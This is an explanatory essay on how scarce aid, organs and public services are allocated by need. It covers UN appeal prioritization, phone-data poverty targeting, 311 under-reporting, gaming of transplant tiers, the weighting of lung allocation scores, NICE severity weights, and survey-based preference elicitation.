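By 7 December 2026, donors had provided 45% of the 2026 appeal (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027*, 2026). That is about $15 billion, or two-thirds of what the priority group alone required. A UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026) says that aid reached 95 million people, while 31 million people with severe needs received none because of both underfunding and lack of access. The appeal had planned to spend about $244 per person, but the money received works out at about $156 for each person reached. Money from outside the appeal may have paid for some of the help, but many people probably got less than planned, which the total number reached would not show. The Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing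 less with less* (October 2026) describes the system as "failing more cheaply, not more efficiently", and reports that for eight months aid for 600,000 displaced people in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, met none of the minimum humanitarian standards.

### Criticism from aid agencies

Serving the most severe cases first can work well. In the two-village example, starting with A and then always going to the village that has waited longest produces the schedule with the lowest social cost. But in that example the truck returns to each village every two days. When funding covers only people above a severity cutoff, those below it get no help until they are badly off enough to qualify. Concern Worldwide US calls hyper-prioritization "an admission of failure" because people who are not at the extreme today will be more vulnerable "tomorrow, next week or next month" if nobody supports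 them. Persad and colleagues made the same objection to treating the sickest transplant patient first when the shortage is permanent.

The severity scale records how bad conditions are now, while deprivation cost depends on how long people will have waited by the time help comes. Suppose one district is at level 4 and will stay there with or without a food delivery, while another is at level 3 but will reach level 5 within a month without one. Ranking by current severity sends the food to the first district, but an assessment that also forecast each district's condition would send it to the second. Such forecasts are hard to make, and 89 non-governmental organizations warned in ReliefWeb's *Collective NGO Statement on Release of the 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* (2025) that severity analysis had reached its limits. These organizations had lost thousands of staff, and with them part of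 their ability to assess needs.

Lilly and Pearson (2026), in *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense*, an article in The New Humanitarian, accept the basic reasoning and credit better assessments with directing aid more accurately, but they object that people are disappearing from the count. The number of people "in need" in UN appeals fell from 339 million in 2023 to 239 million in 2026, although displacement and hunger worsened. New counting methods, which the Norwegian Refugee Council also notes, explain part of the fall, but Lilly and Pearson attribute part of it to political pressure to keep the figures down. Planners drew tighter geographical limits and counted needs caused by shocks such as war or floods, but not those with long-standing structural causes. The 2026 appeal also dropped or began phasing out up to 11 national or regional response plans, and needs in those places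 may go unrecorded.

They also say that planners are supposed to set the target by severity but often set it by how much money they expect, hoping donors will give more to a smaller, more realistic appeal. In their research on responses from Chad to Somalia, changing the amount requested made little difference to what donors gave. If that is right, shrinking the appeal gains little and hides the size of the shortfall. Planners could use a short list to decide where to send the next truck and still publish the full number of people in need beside it, as OCHA did with its figures of 87, 135 and 239 million.

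*UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the newest appeal, published on 7 December 2026, targets 148 million people in 41 countries, 13 million more than in 2026. OCHA estimates that 234 million people need help, and says that a larger share of the response is going to those with the most severe needs. The World Food Programme, by contrast, plans to help fewer people in 2027, 91 million compared with 103 million in 2026, and needs $12.15 billion to do so. In an article on allAfrica (2026), it says it must put the people facing the most severe hunger first.

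## How is need measured, and what happens when people can influence the measure?

Every rule that puts the neediest first, as the UN appeals now do, relies on a measure of need, and even a good rule will serve the wrong people if the measure is wrong. Estimates can be inaccurate, some people may be missing from the data, and people who know how the measure works can change what it records.

### Ranking people by their phone records

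In April 2020 the government of Togo launched Novissi, a cash programme for people who lost work in the COVID-19 lockdown. The government had no income register, so it used the occupations listed in the voter register to identify and pay informal workers around the capital. Later that year it wanted to reach poor people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, but could afford to pay only about 29% of the people there.

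*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped an aid programme choose its recipients. They surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers about their living conditions, matched the answers to records of each person's phone use, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. The programme then paid the subscribers whom the model ranked as poorest.

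Precision is the share of chosen people who are poor, and recall is the share of poor people who are chosen. The two are equal when the programme chooses as many people as are poor, and here both were 47%. Out of every 100 people, 29 were poor and the model picked 29, but only about 14 of those it picked were poor. It missed the other 15 poor people, or 53%. A random draw of 29 people would have found 8 or 9.

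| Method | Poorest 29% reached, rural programme | Poorest 29% reached, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| The poorest occupations | 41% | 52% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's original rule | 22% | 24% |
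| Proxy means test | No data | 63% |

The original rule did worse than chance, but it was meant to reach people the lockdown had put out of work, and they were not necessarily the poorest. A proxy means test scores households on things an interviewer can check, such as family size or roof material. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Togo could not, because it had no up-to-date register of households. The 63% is also a best case, since the test loses accuracy as its data age.

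Even a good method misses many people. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites a review of 42 poverty programmes in 25 countries, in which every programme missed at least 44% of the people it was meant to reach.

The rural survey could not measure consumption, so "poor" was defined by a proxy means test that explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 47% therefore measures how well one estimate agreed with another.

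More people dropped out before the model ranked anyone. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these steps were independent of the ranking, then of every 100 poor people with a phone and a voter card, 71 never got onto the list and the model wrongly rejected another 15, leaving 14. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men. But that check covered only households with matching phone records, and in rural Togo 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men.

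Phone records also capture some kinds of need better than others. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, compared predictions with survey answers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.20 to 0.59 for household assets but only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. Phones can help find people who have been poor for years, but they are little help in finding people who have run out of food this month, which is closer to urgency and to what an emergency programme most needs to know.

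### When a cheaper, worse measure is better

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares phone records with other ways of identifying poor households in southern Bangladesh, where a cash programme aimed to reach the poorest 21% of households. The proxy means test identified 52% of them, phone records 32%, and meetings at which neighbours ranked one another 26%. Random selection would have identified 21%. The meetings were more likely to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because neighbours knew of hardships that consumption figures do not show.

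Accuracy costs money, though. Interviewing a household for the proxy means test cost $1.25 in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4 elsewhere, while adding a household to the phone method costs almost nothing. To compare the methods, the researchers converted consumption into utility with the alpha-fair formula, setting α to 3, and calculated how much of the gain from perfect targeting each method would achieve. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% and phone records 45.1%. In Togo, phone records did slightly better than the proxy means test, at 68.1% against 65.7%. Interviews cost more there, the same $5 million had to cover twice as many households, and phone predictions were more accurate.

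The study applied the same calculation to the social assistance budgets of 95 countries, though no country has yet run the comparison nationally. The proxy means test was the better choice in 66 countries and phone records in 10. In the other 19, the better choice depended on whether costs and accuracy were closer to Bangladesh's or Togo's. When the researchers raised α far enough, the proxy means test became the better choice in Togo too, because missing the very poorest then counted for much more.

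Neither study could show what happens once people know that their phone use affects their income. The simplest method in the table, paying those who spend least on calls, would reward anyone who made their calls on a relative's phone. A complicated model is harder to game, but a family it rejects cannot easily find out why. Nowak suggests letting software put people in a queue for human review but never reject them. But if a programme can pay only 29% of the queue, most people will still get nothing, so the order matters as much as before.

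### Problems that nobody reports

American cities learn about fallen trees and broken pavements largely from residents who contact a service called 311. If a neighbourhood files few reports, it may have few problems, or its residents may not report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a method for telling these cases apart without inspecting the neighbourhood.

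Their method uses duplicate reports. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how often people there report a problem that they can all see. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate λ, the average wait for the first one is 1/λ, and the estimate of λ is

total further reports / total time between first report and inspection.

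Suppose two neighbourhoods each report ten fallen branches, and inspectors take four days to reach each one, or 40 days in all. In the first, residents send 20 further reports of those branches in that time, so λ is 0.5 a day and a branch goes unreported for two days on average. In the second they send 8, so λ is 0.2 and the average is five days. If someone clears away any unreported branch after five days, the chance that a branch is never reported is e^(−5λ), which is 8% in the first neighbourhood and 37% in the second. There were then about 11 fallen branches in the first neighbourhood and 16 in the second.

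In New York, the method gave an average delay of 2.2 days before anyone reported a hazardous tree in Manhattan, and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements and sewers, the delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Residents reported problems faster in areas that were denser, richer and whiter and had more graduates. Delays in inspection and repair widened the gap. In Manhattan, the city typically dealt with the most dangerous problems within 2 days of when they occurred, compared with 14 days in Queens. The New York inspection policies could not remove the gap in reporting, because their waiting times start only when a report arrives.

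The method needs independent witnesses, so it suits potholes but not bedbugs, which a family may discuss and then report once. The city must also keep duplicate reports. Liu and colleagues suggest that agencies could rank problems by when they probably began instead of when someone reported them, and could send inspectors unprompted to areas with low reporting rates. Without such a correction, a fairness rule can reproduce the gap in reporting. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a system for sorting New York complaints whose fairness term divides the attention each area gets by its number of complaints, so an area where people rarely complain appears to be getting its fair share.

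More reporting would not necessarily close the gap, as a study of Boston's sidewalks shows. The city scored the condition of every stretch of sidewalk from 0 to 100 in 2012 and again in 2015. *Where the Sidewalk Ends* (de Benedictis-Kessner, 2023) found that the average score rose by 1.6 points in areas with an above-median share of white residents and fell by 0.9 in the others. In the less white areas, sidewalks improved as much as elsewhere only on streets with at least three repair requests. In the whiter areas, they improved with or without requests. The differences are small on a 100-point scale, and race and requests together explained less than 1% of the variation between streets. But they suggest that residents of some areas had to ask for repairs that others got without asking.

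### Chicago stops waiting for calls

Chicago used to trim its street trees area by area on a five-year cycle. After the city introduced its 311 request line in 1999, crews went where residents asked. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning Inefficient Tree Trimming Operations at the Bureau of Forestry* (2019) cites a 2009 consultants' review, which found that 40% of street trees had gone untrimmed for ten years or more. Crews spent much of their day driving between requests. Service also differed widely across the city. Between 2011 and 2018, crews completed 10,431 requests in the 34th Ward and 7,350 in the 46th, 48th and 49th combined.

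In April 2023 Chicago returned to trimming trees by area, in 800 squares, and now takes individual requests only in emergencies. Illinois Answers Project, a news organisation, found that after 18 months crews were trimming 118% more trees than before. The city had also roughly doubled the number of trucks, so the number of trees trimmed per truck rose by only about 9%. Budgeted forestry staff grew by less than a third, so the number trimmed per budgeted worker rose by about 66%. The City of Chicago's *Area Trimming* reports a 352% rise, but it compares the spring of 2022 with the spring of 2023. Crews spent most of the spring of 2019 removing trees instead of trimming them, and if they did the same in 2022, the starting figure may have been unusually low.

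Many of the old requests came from majority-white wards on the North and Northwest Sides, while the wards that gained most from the new system are on the South and West Sides. But the city also lost useful information, because requests can include details about a particular tree that a schedule leaves out, even though they are a poor measure of how many trees need attention. One resident with a branch hanging over his yard told Illinois Answers Project that his ward office could not say how long he would wait. The city's inspector general, Deborah Witzburg, wants both planned rounds and a way to respond to urgent cases.

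### When treatment earns priority

Doctors often control the measure of need, because many rules infer how ill patients are from their treatment. In October 2018 the United States replaced its three tiers for adults on the active heart transplant waiting list with six. The new top tier includes patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. The second includes patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery that helps a weak heart. High-dose heart drugs, which could previously put a patient in the top tier, now qualify a patient only for the third. For some patients either a pump or drugs would be reasonable, and choosing the pump now gets them a heart sooner.

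Use of balloon pumps rose after the change. Fewer than one in ten heart recipients had a pump before it, and roughly one in four did soon afterwards. But that comparison exaggerates how much doctors changed their practice. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates have pumps and there are 20 hearts. If pumps carry no priority, about 2 of the 20 recipients will have one. If patients with pumps go first, 10 will, even though no doctor has treated anyone differently.

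A better test includes everyone who joins the list. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (Parker et al., 2020) compared candidates listed in the first months of the new system with those listed in the same months a year earlier. The share with balloon pumps rose by about 4 percentage points, and the share on low-dose heart drugs fell by about 18. The share whose doctors asked for an exception to the normal criteria rose by about 12 points, three times the increase for balloon pumps. Far more patients entered the second tier than expected from their condition under the old pattern of treatment.

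Doctors seeking an earlier heart for their patients would produce these figures, but so would other causes. A balloon pump usually keeps a patient in a hospital bed, so it suits a wait of days much better than a wait of months. When the new rules shortened the wait for these patients, the pump became a better treatment on medical grounds. Some doctors may also have begun to list very ill patients who would previously have died before a heart arrived. Treatment figures alone cannot separate these motives, and one doctor may have several.

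Deaths on the waiting list fell after the change, and candidates received hearts sooner. Early results suggested a sharp drop in survival after transplant. *An Early Investigation of Outcomes With the New 2018 Donor Heart Allocation System in the United States* (Cogswell et al., 2020) put 180-day survival at about 78%, compared with 93% before. Much of that drop was probably due to reporting, because hospitals report a death soon after it happens but confirm survival only at scheduled checks, so early data overrepresent deaths. Later studies disagreed about whether survival had fallen, but the differences they found were much smaller. The new rules also sent hearts over longer distances, so even a real fall would not show that the pumps caused it.

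### Spending credits to claim priority

People who describe their own urgency can exaggerate it, and a rule that they face only once can do little to stop them. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, cite a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980. When there are at least three outcomes, only one rule ensures that nobody can gain by misstating their preferences and never picks an outcome that could be improved for one person without making another worse off. That rule chooses a person at random and gives them their favourite outcome, drawing a second person if there is a tie to break. For a scarce place in a queue, this amounts to a lottery.

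Karma mechanisms give everyone credits that they cannot buy, sell or give away, whereas charging money favours people who can afford to pay. Elokda and colleagues use the example of a motorway whose fast lane has limited capacity.

Suppose five drivers have 10 credits each and the lane has room for two. They bid 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two highest bidders get in, and each pays the lowest winning bid, 5. The system shares the 10 credits it collects equally, so each driver gets 2. The winners end the day with 7 credits and the others with 12, which leaves the others better placed to win tomorrow.

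Bidding with limited credits gives drivers a reason not to overstate their urgency. Suppose the fast lane is worth 5 to a driver on urgent days, which are one day in five, and 1 on other days. If everybody claims to be in a hurry, the lane goes to random drivers, and each entry is worth 1.8 on average. If drivers save their credits for urgent days, and those days are spread evenly, each driver still gets in one day in five, but each entry is worth 5. A driver who bids high on an ordinary day gains 1 but risks missing a gain of 5 later in the week.

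Elokda and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, drivers who each bid in their own interest reach the allocation that maximizes long-run Nash welfare, the product of everyone's gains over time. Maximizing this product is equivalent to proportional fairness, which doesn't require a common scale of need, so nobody has to judge whether one driver's emergency is worse than another's.

Giving every driver the same karma budget is convenient if their needs are similar over time, but otherwise it is unfair. A driver who goes to hospital for dialysis three times a week will run out of credits on the same budget as one who is late for work once a month. The operator could give the first driver more, but it would then have to measure need, with all the problems karma was supposed to avoid.

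The mechanism also depends on people expecting to use it again. A patient who needs a liver to survive the week has no reason to save credits. If ten such patients have 10 credits each, all of them will bid 10, and a lottery will decide. If one of them spent 3 credits last month on a quicker appointment, that patient will lose to the other nine, however ill they are. Karma therefore suits roads, electricity and other things people use repeatedly, but it cannot replace triage.

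### Fine scores or broad categories

A fine-grained score can reflect small differences in need only to the extent that the measure detects them. In rural Togo, the phone score reached 47% of the poorest, while paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have reached 39%. In the national simulation, the phone score did only 2 points better than paying everyone in the poorest cantons. By giving up those 2 points, a government would get a rule that anyone could check and that people could influence only by moving house or lying about their address.

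Broad categories change who has an incentive to exaggerate, but they do not remove it. Suppose that 100 patients have scores spread evenly from 1 to 100, and that any of them could add 5 points by overstating their symptoms. If the hospital ranks them by score, almost everyone can move up 5 places. If it sorts them into four tiers of 25 and draws lots within each, only patients within 5 points of the next tier gain anything. In each tier below the top, that is one patient in five, and each of them moves up 25 places on average, so the average gain across the tier is still 5 places.

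When exaggeration has no downside, tiers help, because most patients have no reason to lie and the hospital can concentrate its checks near the boundaries. But when exaggeration does have a downside, tiers can increase it. Few doctors would put in a balloon pump to move a patient up 5 places, since the device can cause bleeding and infection, but 25 places might justify the risk. Tiers also discard real information, so in the example a patient with a score of 99 may wait behind one with a score of 77.

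The American heart rules have few tiers, but doctors could still move patients between them because treatment decided the tier. Changing the number of tiers would not have prevented this. For some patients, the new rules require test results that show failing circulation, which helps because doctors have less control over those results than over the choice of device. But the rules also allow exceptions for patients who do not fit the criteria, and the use of exceptions grew most. The lung score's points for patients who are hard to match can be as finely graded as laboratory tests allow, because a patient cannot exaggerate a blood test.

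## Who sets the priorities?

Even with a perfect measure of need, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give need relative to distance, cost or time already waited. In practice, a committee, a team of programmers, relief workers or survey respondents may make that decision.

### The committee behind the American lung score

Federal law lists what the OPTN must consider when it allocates organs, but it doesn't set a weight for each consideration. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing for the board that approved the score, match each part of the score to a legal duty. The regulation requires the OPTN to rank patients by medical urgency, so the score gives points for the risk of dying on the waiting list. The regulation also requires policies that avoid futile transplants, promote access, meet the particular needs of children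 and make organ placement efficient, and these duties account for most of the other points. Where a patient lives or joins the list may count only as far as the regulation's requirements make necessary. The OPTN could cite the same duties for a score that put 60% of the weight on urgency or for one that put 60% on survival after transplant.

The earlier system also had implicit weights, although nobody had chosen them as weights. It sorted candidates into 36 classes, largely by distance and blood type, and compared their medical scores only within a class. A slightly ill patient 249 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank ahead of a dying patient 251 nautical miles away. An analysis of past rankings found that, for adult donors' lungs, the closest equivalent points system would put about 81% of the weight on distance and 10% on medical priority.

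To choose new weights, the committee first asked the public. In the analytic hierarchy process, participants compare goals two at a time, and a formula turns the comparisons into percentages. Suppose a participant considers survival twice as important as access, and access three times as important as efficiency. The ratios are 6 to 3 to 1, so the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the participant then says survival is only four times as important as efficiency, the answers conflict. Averaging each goal's ratios, a common way to reconcile them, gives about 56%, 32% and 12%.

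The exercise drew 196 participants, including patients, transplant professionals and interested members of the public. They thought that survival with and without a transplant should each count for about a quarter, and they ranked efficiency low. Respondents from the organizations that recover organs and arrange their transport ranked it higher, so the result depended partly on who took part. Miller and Alcorn describe the results inconsistently. Their percentages for the other goals leave about 8% for patients who are biologically hard to match, but elsewhere they put that share at about 40%.

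The committee followed the survey in weighting survival, children (20%) and efficiency (10%). It gave previous organ donors 5% instead of the 12% participants favoured, because such donors rarely need a lung and the extra points would have had to come from other criteria.

Simulations then compared possible weights.

| Simulated rule | Deaths on the waiting list | Recipients who died within two years | Median distance, nautical miles |
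|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| Equal weight on urgency and survival after transplant, 10% on efficiency | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| The same, with 15% on efficiency | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| The same, with 20% on efficiency | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| Urgency counts double, 10% on efficiency | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

The committee chose equal weights, the rule in the second row. Counting urgency double would have prevented 29 more deaths on the list, but the committee reported that equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. The table only weakly supports that. Equal weights lowered the share of recipients who died within two years by 0.27 percentage points, which would offset the 29 deaths only if there were more than 10,000 recipients. The committee had other reasons, including the survey and the value it placed on how long a transplant lasts.

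Work by a team at MIT and UNOS also supported the 10% weight for efficiency. Committees had usually picked weights, simulated them and tried again if the results looked bad. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a tool that lets users state the outcomes they want, such as a median distance below 200 miles, and finds weights to produce them. When the team plotted deaths against distance, the curve bent at a weight of about 10%. Below that, lungs travelled farther with little reduction in deaths, and above it, deaths rose quickly. The bend is a sensible place to set the weight, but people still have to judge how much extra travel is justified to prevent a death.

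### What happened after the launch

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* (2024), the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years, and the median distance from donor to recipient doubled from 192 to 385 nautical miles. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in survival six months after transplant.

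These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed. The simulation had predicted distance closely and had correctly predicted fewer deaths, but it had also predicted a lower transplant rate, and the rate rose. It also failed to predict a harm to patients with blood type O, whose transplant rate fell to 218 per 100 patient-years after the launch. In September 2023 the OPTN changed the scale that converts blood type into points, and the rate recovered to 263, about its level under the earlier system. The simulations that guided the blood-type weight used records from 2009 to 2011.

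The greater distances brought a different problem, as more lungs went to patients out of the official order. HRSA reported the rise in October 2025 and said that it had coincided with the new score. The following month the board made its emergency decision to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15%. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the lung committee, which includes transplant recipients, unanimously opposed the change because it feared that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting.

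In the 2021 simulation, the same increase in weight added 9 deaths on the list and shortened the median distance by 70 nautical miles. But the board also replaced the scale that converts distance into points, and this matters more than the weight. Under the formulas HRSA published, a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor now scores 9 points more than an otherwise identical patient 1,000 miles away, up from 1.3 points before the change.

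The effect on urgent patients can be worked out from the urgency formula. If *d* is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, the 2023 score gave

25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

points. The curve is steep for the sickest patients because, as the committee reasoned, one lost day is a quarter of the remaining chance for someone with four days left and a hundredth for someone with a hundred. A patient who can expect 100 days gets 9.7 points, and one who can expect 200 gets 3.4. Suppose the patient with 100 days is 1,000 miles from the donor, the patient with 200 days is 400 miles away, and they are otherwise the same. In 2023 the sicker patient came first, with a lead of 6.3 points on urgency and a deficit of 1.3 on distance. Under the new rules, the urgency lead is 6.0 points and the distance deficit is 9, so the healthier patient gets the lung.

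The board had a serious reason to act, because the weights protect nobody when hospitals and organ recovery organizations depart from the official order. An order that people follow may therefore serve urgent patients better than a fairer one that they bypass. HRSA does not expect the change to end out-of-order allocation, though. A physician who commented anonymously on the agency's website argued that public scrutiny had already brought it back down to its earlier level, and that the OPTN should simply have enforced its rules. The monitoring plan treats the months of greater scrutiny before the change as a separate period, which should help to test whether scrutiny had this effect.

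Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, proposed taking all 5 points from the 20 that go to children, as a less harmful way to make room for them. The committee's 2021 analysis gives this some support, because children's transplant rates in the simulations were already high at weights between 10% and 20%. The committee had chosen the top of that range out of caution and because survey respondents ranked children among their highest priorities.

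### What severity is worth to NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, mainly by comparing their cost with the quality-adjusted life years they add. Since 2022 it has given those years more weight when an illness is severe. Its committees estimate how many quality-adjusted life years patients will lose under current treatment, compared with people of the same age and sex who do not have the illness. If the loss is at least 12 years, or at least 85% of what the patients would otherwise have had, the benefit of a new treatment is multiplied by 1.2. If it is at least 18 years, or at least 95%, the benefit is multiplied by 1.7. If the two measures give different weights, the committee uses the higher one.

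The two tests give extra weight to different patients. Suppose a typical 70-year-old patient would have 10 quality-adjusted years ahead without the illness and has 1 with it. The loss of 9 years is too small to count on the absolute test, but it is 90% of the total, so the weight is 1.2. A 30-year-old patient whose prospects fall from 38 years to 18 loses only 53%, but the loss of 20 years gives a weight of 1.7. If NICE would normally accept a cost of up to £30,000 for each year gained, it would accept up to £36,000 for the older patient and £51,000 for the younger.

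These weights replaced a rule that favoured treatments for people near the end of life. NICE set them so that the new rule would cost about as much as the old one, so the budget determined their size more than any estimate of how much the public cares about severity. In 2024 NICE rejected Enhertu, a drug for one type of advanced breast cancer, after its committee had applied the 1.2 weight. Patient groups blamed the change of rule, which gave some cancers less weight than before. But giving every severe illness the higher weight would have taken money from other patients, whose illnesses rarely make the news.

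As with any tiered system, a small difference near a cut-off can have a large effect. An illness that takes 94% of a patient's remaining healthy years gets a weight of 1.2 and one that takes 95% gets 1.7, so revising a forecast by one percentage point can raise the acceptable price by 42%. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to argue about the forecast.

### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston's school district asked researchers at MIT to choose new start times for its schools. Their leader, Dimitris Bertsimas, had helped prove the 2011 theorem on the price of fairness. The team had already rerouted the city's school buses, which saved about $5 million a year. Start times affect bus costs because a bus can serve several schools if they open at different hours. The city's objective also rewarded later starts for teenagers, who tend to fall asleep late, and earlier finishes for young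 children, so that fewer would travel home in the dark.

The city's School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, voted unanimously for these priorities in December 2017. The resulting timetable would have changed the start times of most schools, with some elementary schools opening as early as 7:15. Parents protested that they could not rearrange work and childcare, and the district withdrew the timetable about two weeks after publishing it.

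The district had surveyed families about their preferred hours but had not asked how much disruption they would accept for the sake of teenagers' sleep. Families saw the timetable only when it was finished. The plan gave too little weight to the disruption of families' existing arrangements, and the people who would bear that disruption knew best how large it would be.

According to the MIT team, schools with more white pupils tended to have the more popular hours under the old timetable, and the new plan would have spread those hours more evenly. Withdrawing the plan kept that advantage in place. Families about to lose good hours also had more reason to protest than those who would have gained from the change, so the size of a protest is a poor guide to how many people a change would hurt, and this one doesn't show that the old timetable was fairer.

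### People who do the work

Relief workers know which trade-offs arise in the field. In 2014 Erica Gralla, Jarrod Goentzel and Charles Fine published a survey in which 18 experienced humanitarian logisticians compared hypothetical delivery plans. The plans differed in how much aid arrived, how fast, at what cost, and how far they favoured the most important goods and the most vulnerable communities. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight the logisticians gave each feature. The amount delivered mattered most and cost mattered least, whereas the objective that relief planning took from commercial trucking puts cost first. The logisticians wanted to favour vulnerable communities and vital goods, but not to the exclusion of everything else.

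That last preference is easier to express as a weight than as a strict tier, so modellers can use the survey as guidance. However, the survey doesn't show what aid recipients want, and logisticians choosing a plan in a questionnaire don't have to justify the fuel costs to a donor.

Officials may agree on a goal without agreeing on what it means for their work. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration*, interviewed 36 employees from ten departments of a large American city between 2021 and 2022. A community coalition had persuaded the city to set up an Equity Office, which defined its goal as a city where "race is no longer an indicator of one's quality of life". That definition describes the intended result but doesn't specify whether a road crew should consider a neighbourhood's race, its poverty or the depth of its potholes when deciding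 what to repair first.

Employees understood equity in different ways, and without formal roles and responsibilities it was hard to hold anyone to account for it. The Equity Office had recruited the first group of interviewees and attended their interviews, so those interviewees may have been cautious about what they said. For that reason, the researchers recruited the second group directly.

If the city has not set a weight for social priority, whoever writes the work schedule decides which repair comes first, or the software's default settings determine it.

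### Turning people's choices into weights

Researchers who want to give the public a say often ask people to choose between two invented cases, many times over. A common way to convert the answers into weights is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case a positive number *w* and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = *w*ₐ / (*w*ₐ + *w*ᵦ).

If 75% of people choose patient A over patient B, then A's weight is three times B's. If 80% choose B over C, B's weight is four times C's. The weights are then 12, 4 and 1, so the model predicts that 12 in 13 people, or 92%, would choose A over C. A related model gives weights to features such as age or time waited and adds them up for each patient, so it can score patients who weren't in the survey.

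Rachel Freedman and colleagues applied the method to kidney exchange in 2020. Their online participants chose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking and general health. On a scale where a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other serious illness had a weight of 1, a 30-year-old heavy drinker had about 0.10 and a 70-year-old who rarely drank about 0.07. The researchers used these weights only to choose between matchings with equal numbers of transplants, so the participants' preferences could change who received a kidney but not how many people did. This limits the damage if the preferences are wrong, but it does not settle whether a past drinking habit should count against a patient at all.

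The WeBuildAI project, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, involved people with a direct stake in a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to local organizations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as travel distance, poverty and how recently an organization had received food. For each donation, the models' rankings of possible recipients counted as votes, and the charity's dispatcher saw the top-ranked organizations. Tests on past donations suggested that this would send more food to poorer areas without much longer trips. Participants also had to decide how many votes each group should get, and they gave the staff the largest share. So even when a system is built on people's preferences, someone must still decide whose preferences count for more.

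### How stable the choices are

A survey can find the right weights only if people have settled preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same participants the same questions about who should receive a kidney, ten times over two weeks. On controversial pairs of patients, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

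The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish answering errors from a weak preference. Suppose someone firmly believes that patient A should come before patient B, but picks B one time in seven because of tiredness or a slip. The model estimates A's claim to be six times as strong as B's, even though the person believes on reflection that A should always come first. It gives the same estimate for someone who is truly torn and answers in the same proportions.

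For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about their reasons for choosing between patients. Ten of them applied cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. Someone might ignore age up to 60 and count it heavily after that. A model with a single weight for age would then wrongly favour a patient of 30 over one of 45. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of these six said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

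People may reach a better view after an hour's discussion. If they do, a survey of their first answers captures the wrong preference, even if it records those answers precisely. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and a large role for human oversight. The sample shows a range of attitudes but is too small to estimate how common each one is in the population.

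Combining many people's answers causes a separate problem. Suppose 80 city residents always choose the nearer of two patients, and 20 rural residents never let distance decide. The pooled model predicts that a typical person chooses the nearer patient about 80% to 90% of the time, though nobody in the survey does, and the rural residents' answers only slightly reduce the weight on distance. Nowak warns that pooled models can return a rule that no participant holds, or rank highest an option that harms a minority. His own model for humanitarian aid keeps eight sets of weights and combines them according to each participant's background. He has so far tested it only on invented respondents, because real people's answers can't be checked against a known correct result.

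### Asking people which claims should count

A survey of paired choices can measure only the features its designers include. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Equity in Public Sector Data-Driven Decision Making*, explored which features should count. They showed small business owners in an American city storyboards of ways the building department might consider equity when handling permits. Many public programmes would give priority to businesses owned by women or members of minorities, but the owners, including those in these groups, rejected the idea that their identity should earn them an advantage. They preferred to consider the needs of the neighbourhood, the complexity of the application, and how badly a delay would hurt the business.

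They also feared that letting the city collect data on owners' race and gender would make existing disparities worse. Yet they saw that people could use the same data to prove unfair treatment and hold the city to account. Kim and colleagues suggest that an independent body could hold the data and audit the department. The department could then rank applications by the cost of delay, while the auditor checked whether minority owners still waited longer.

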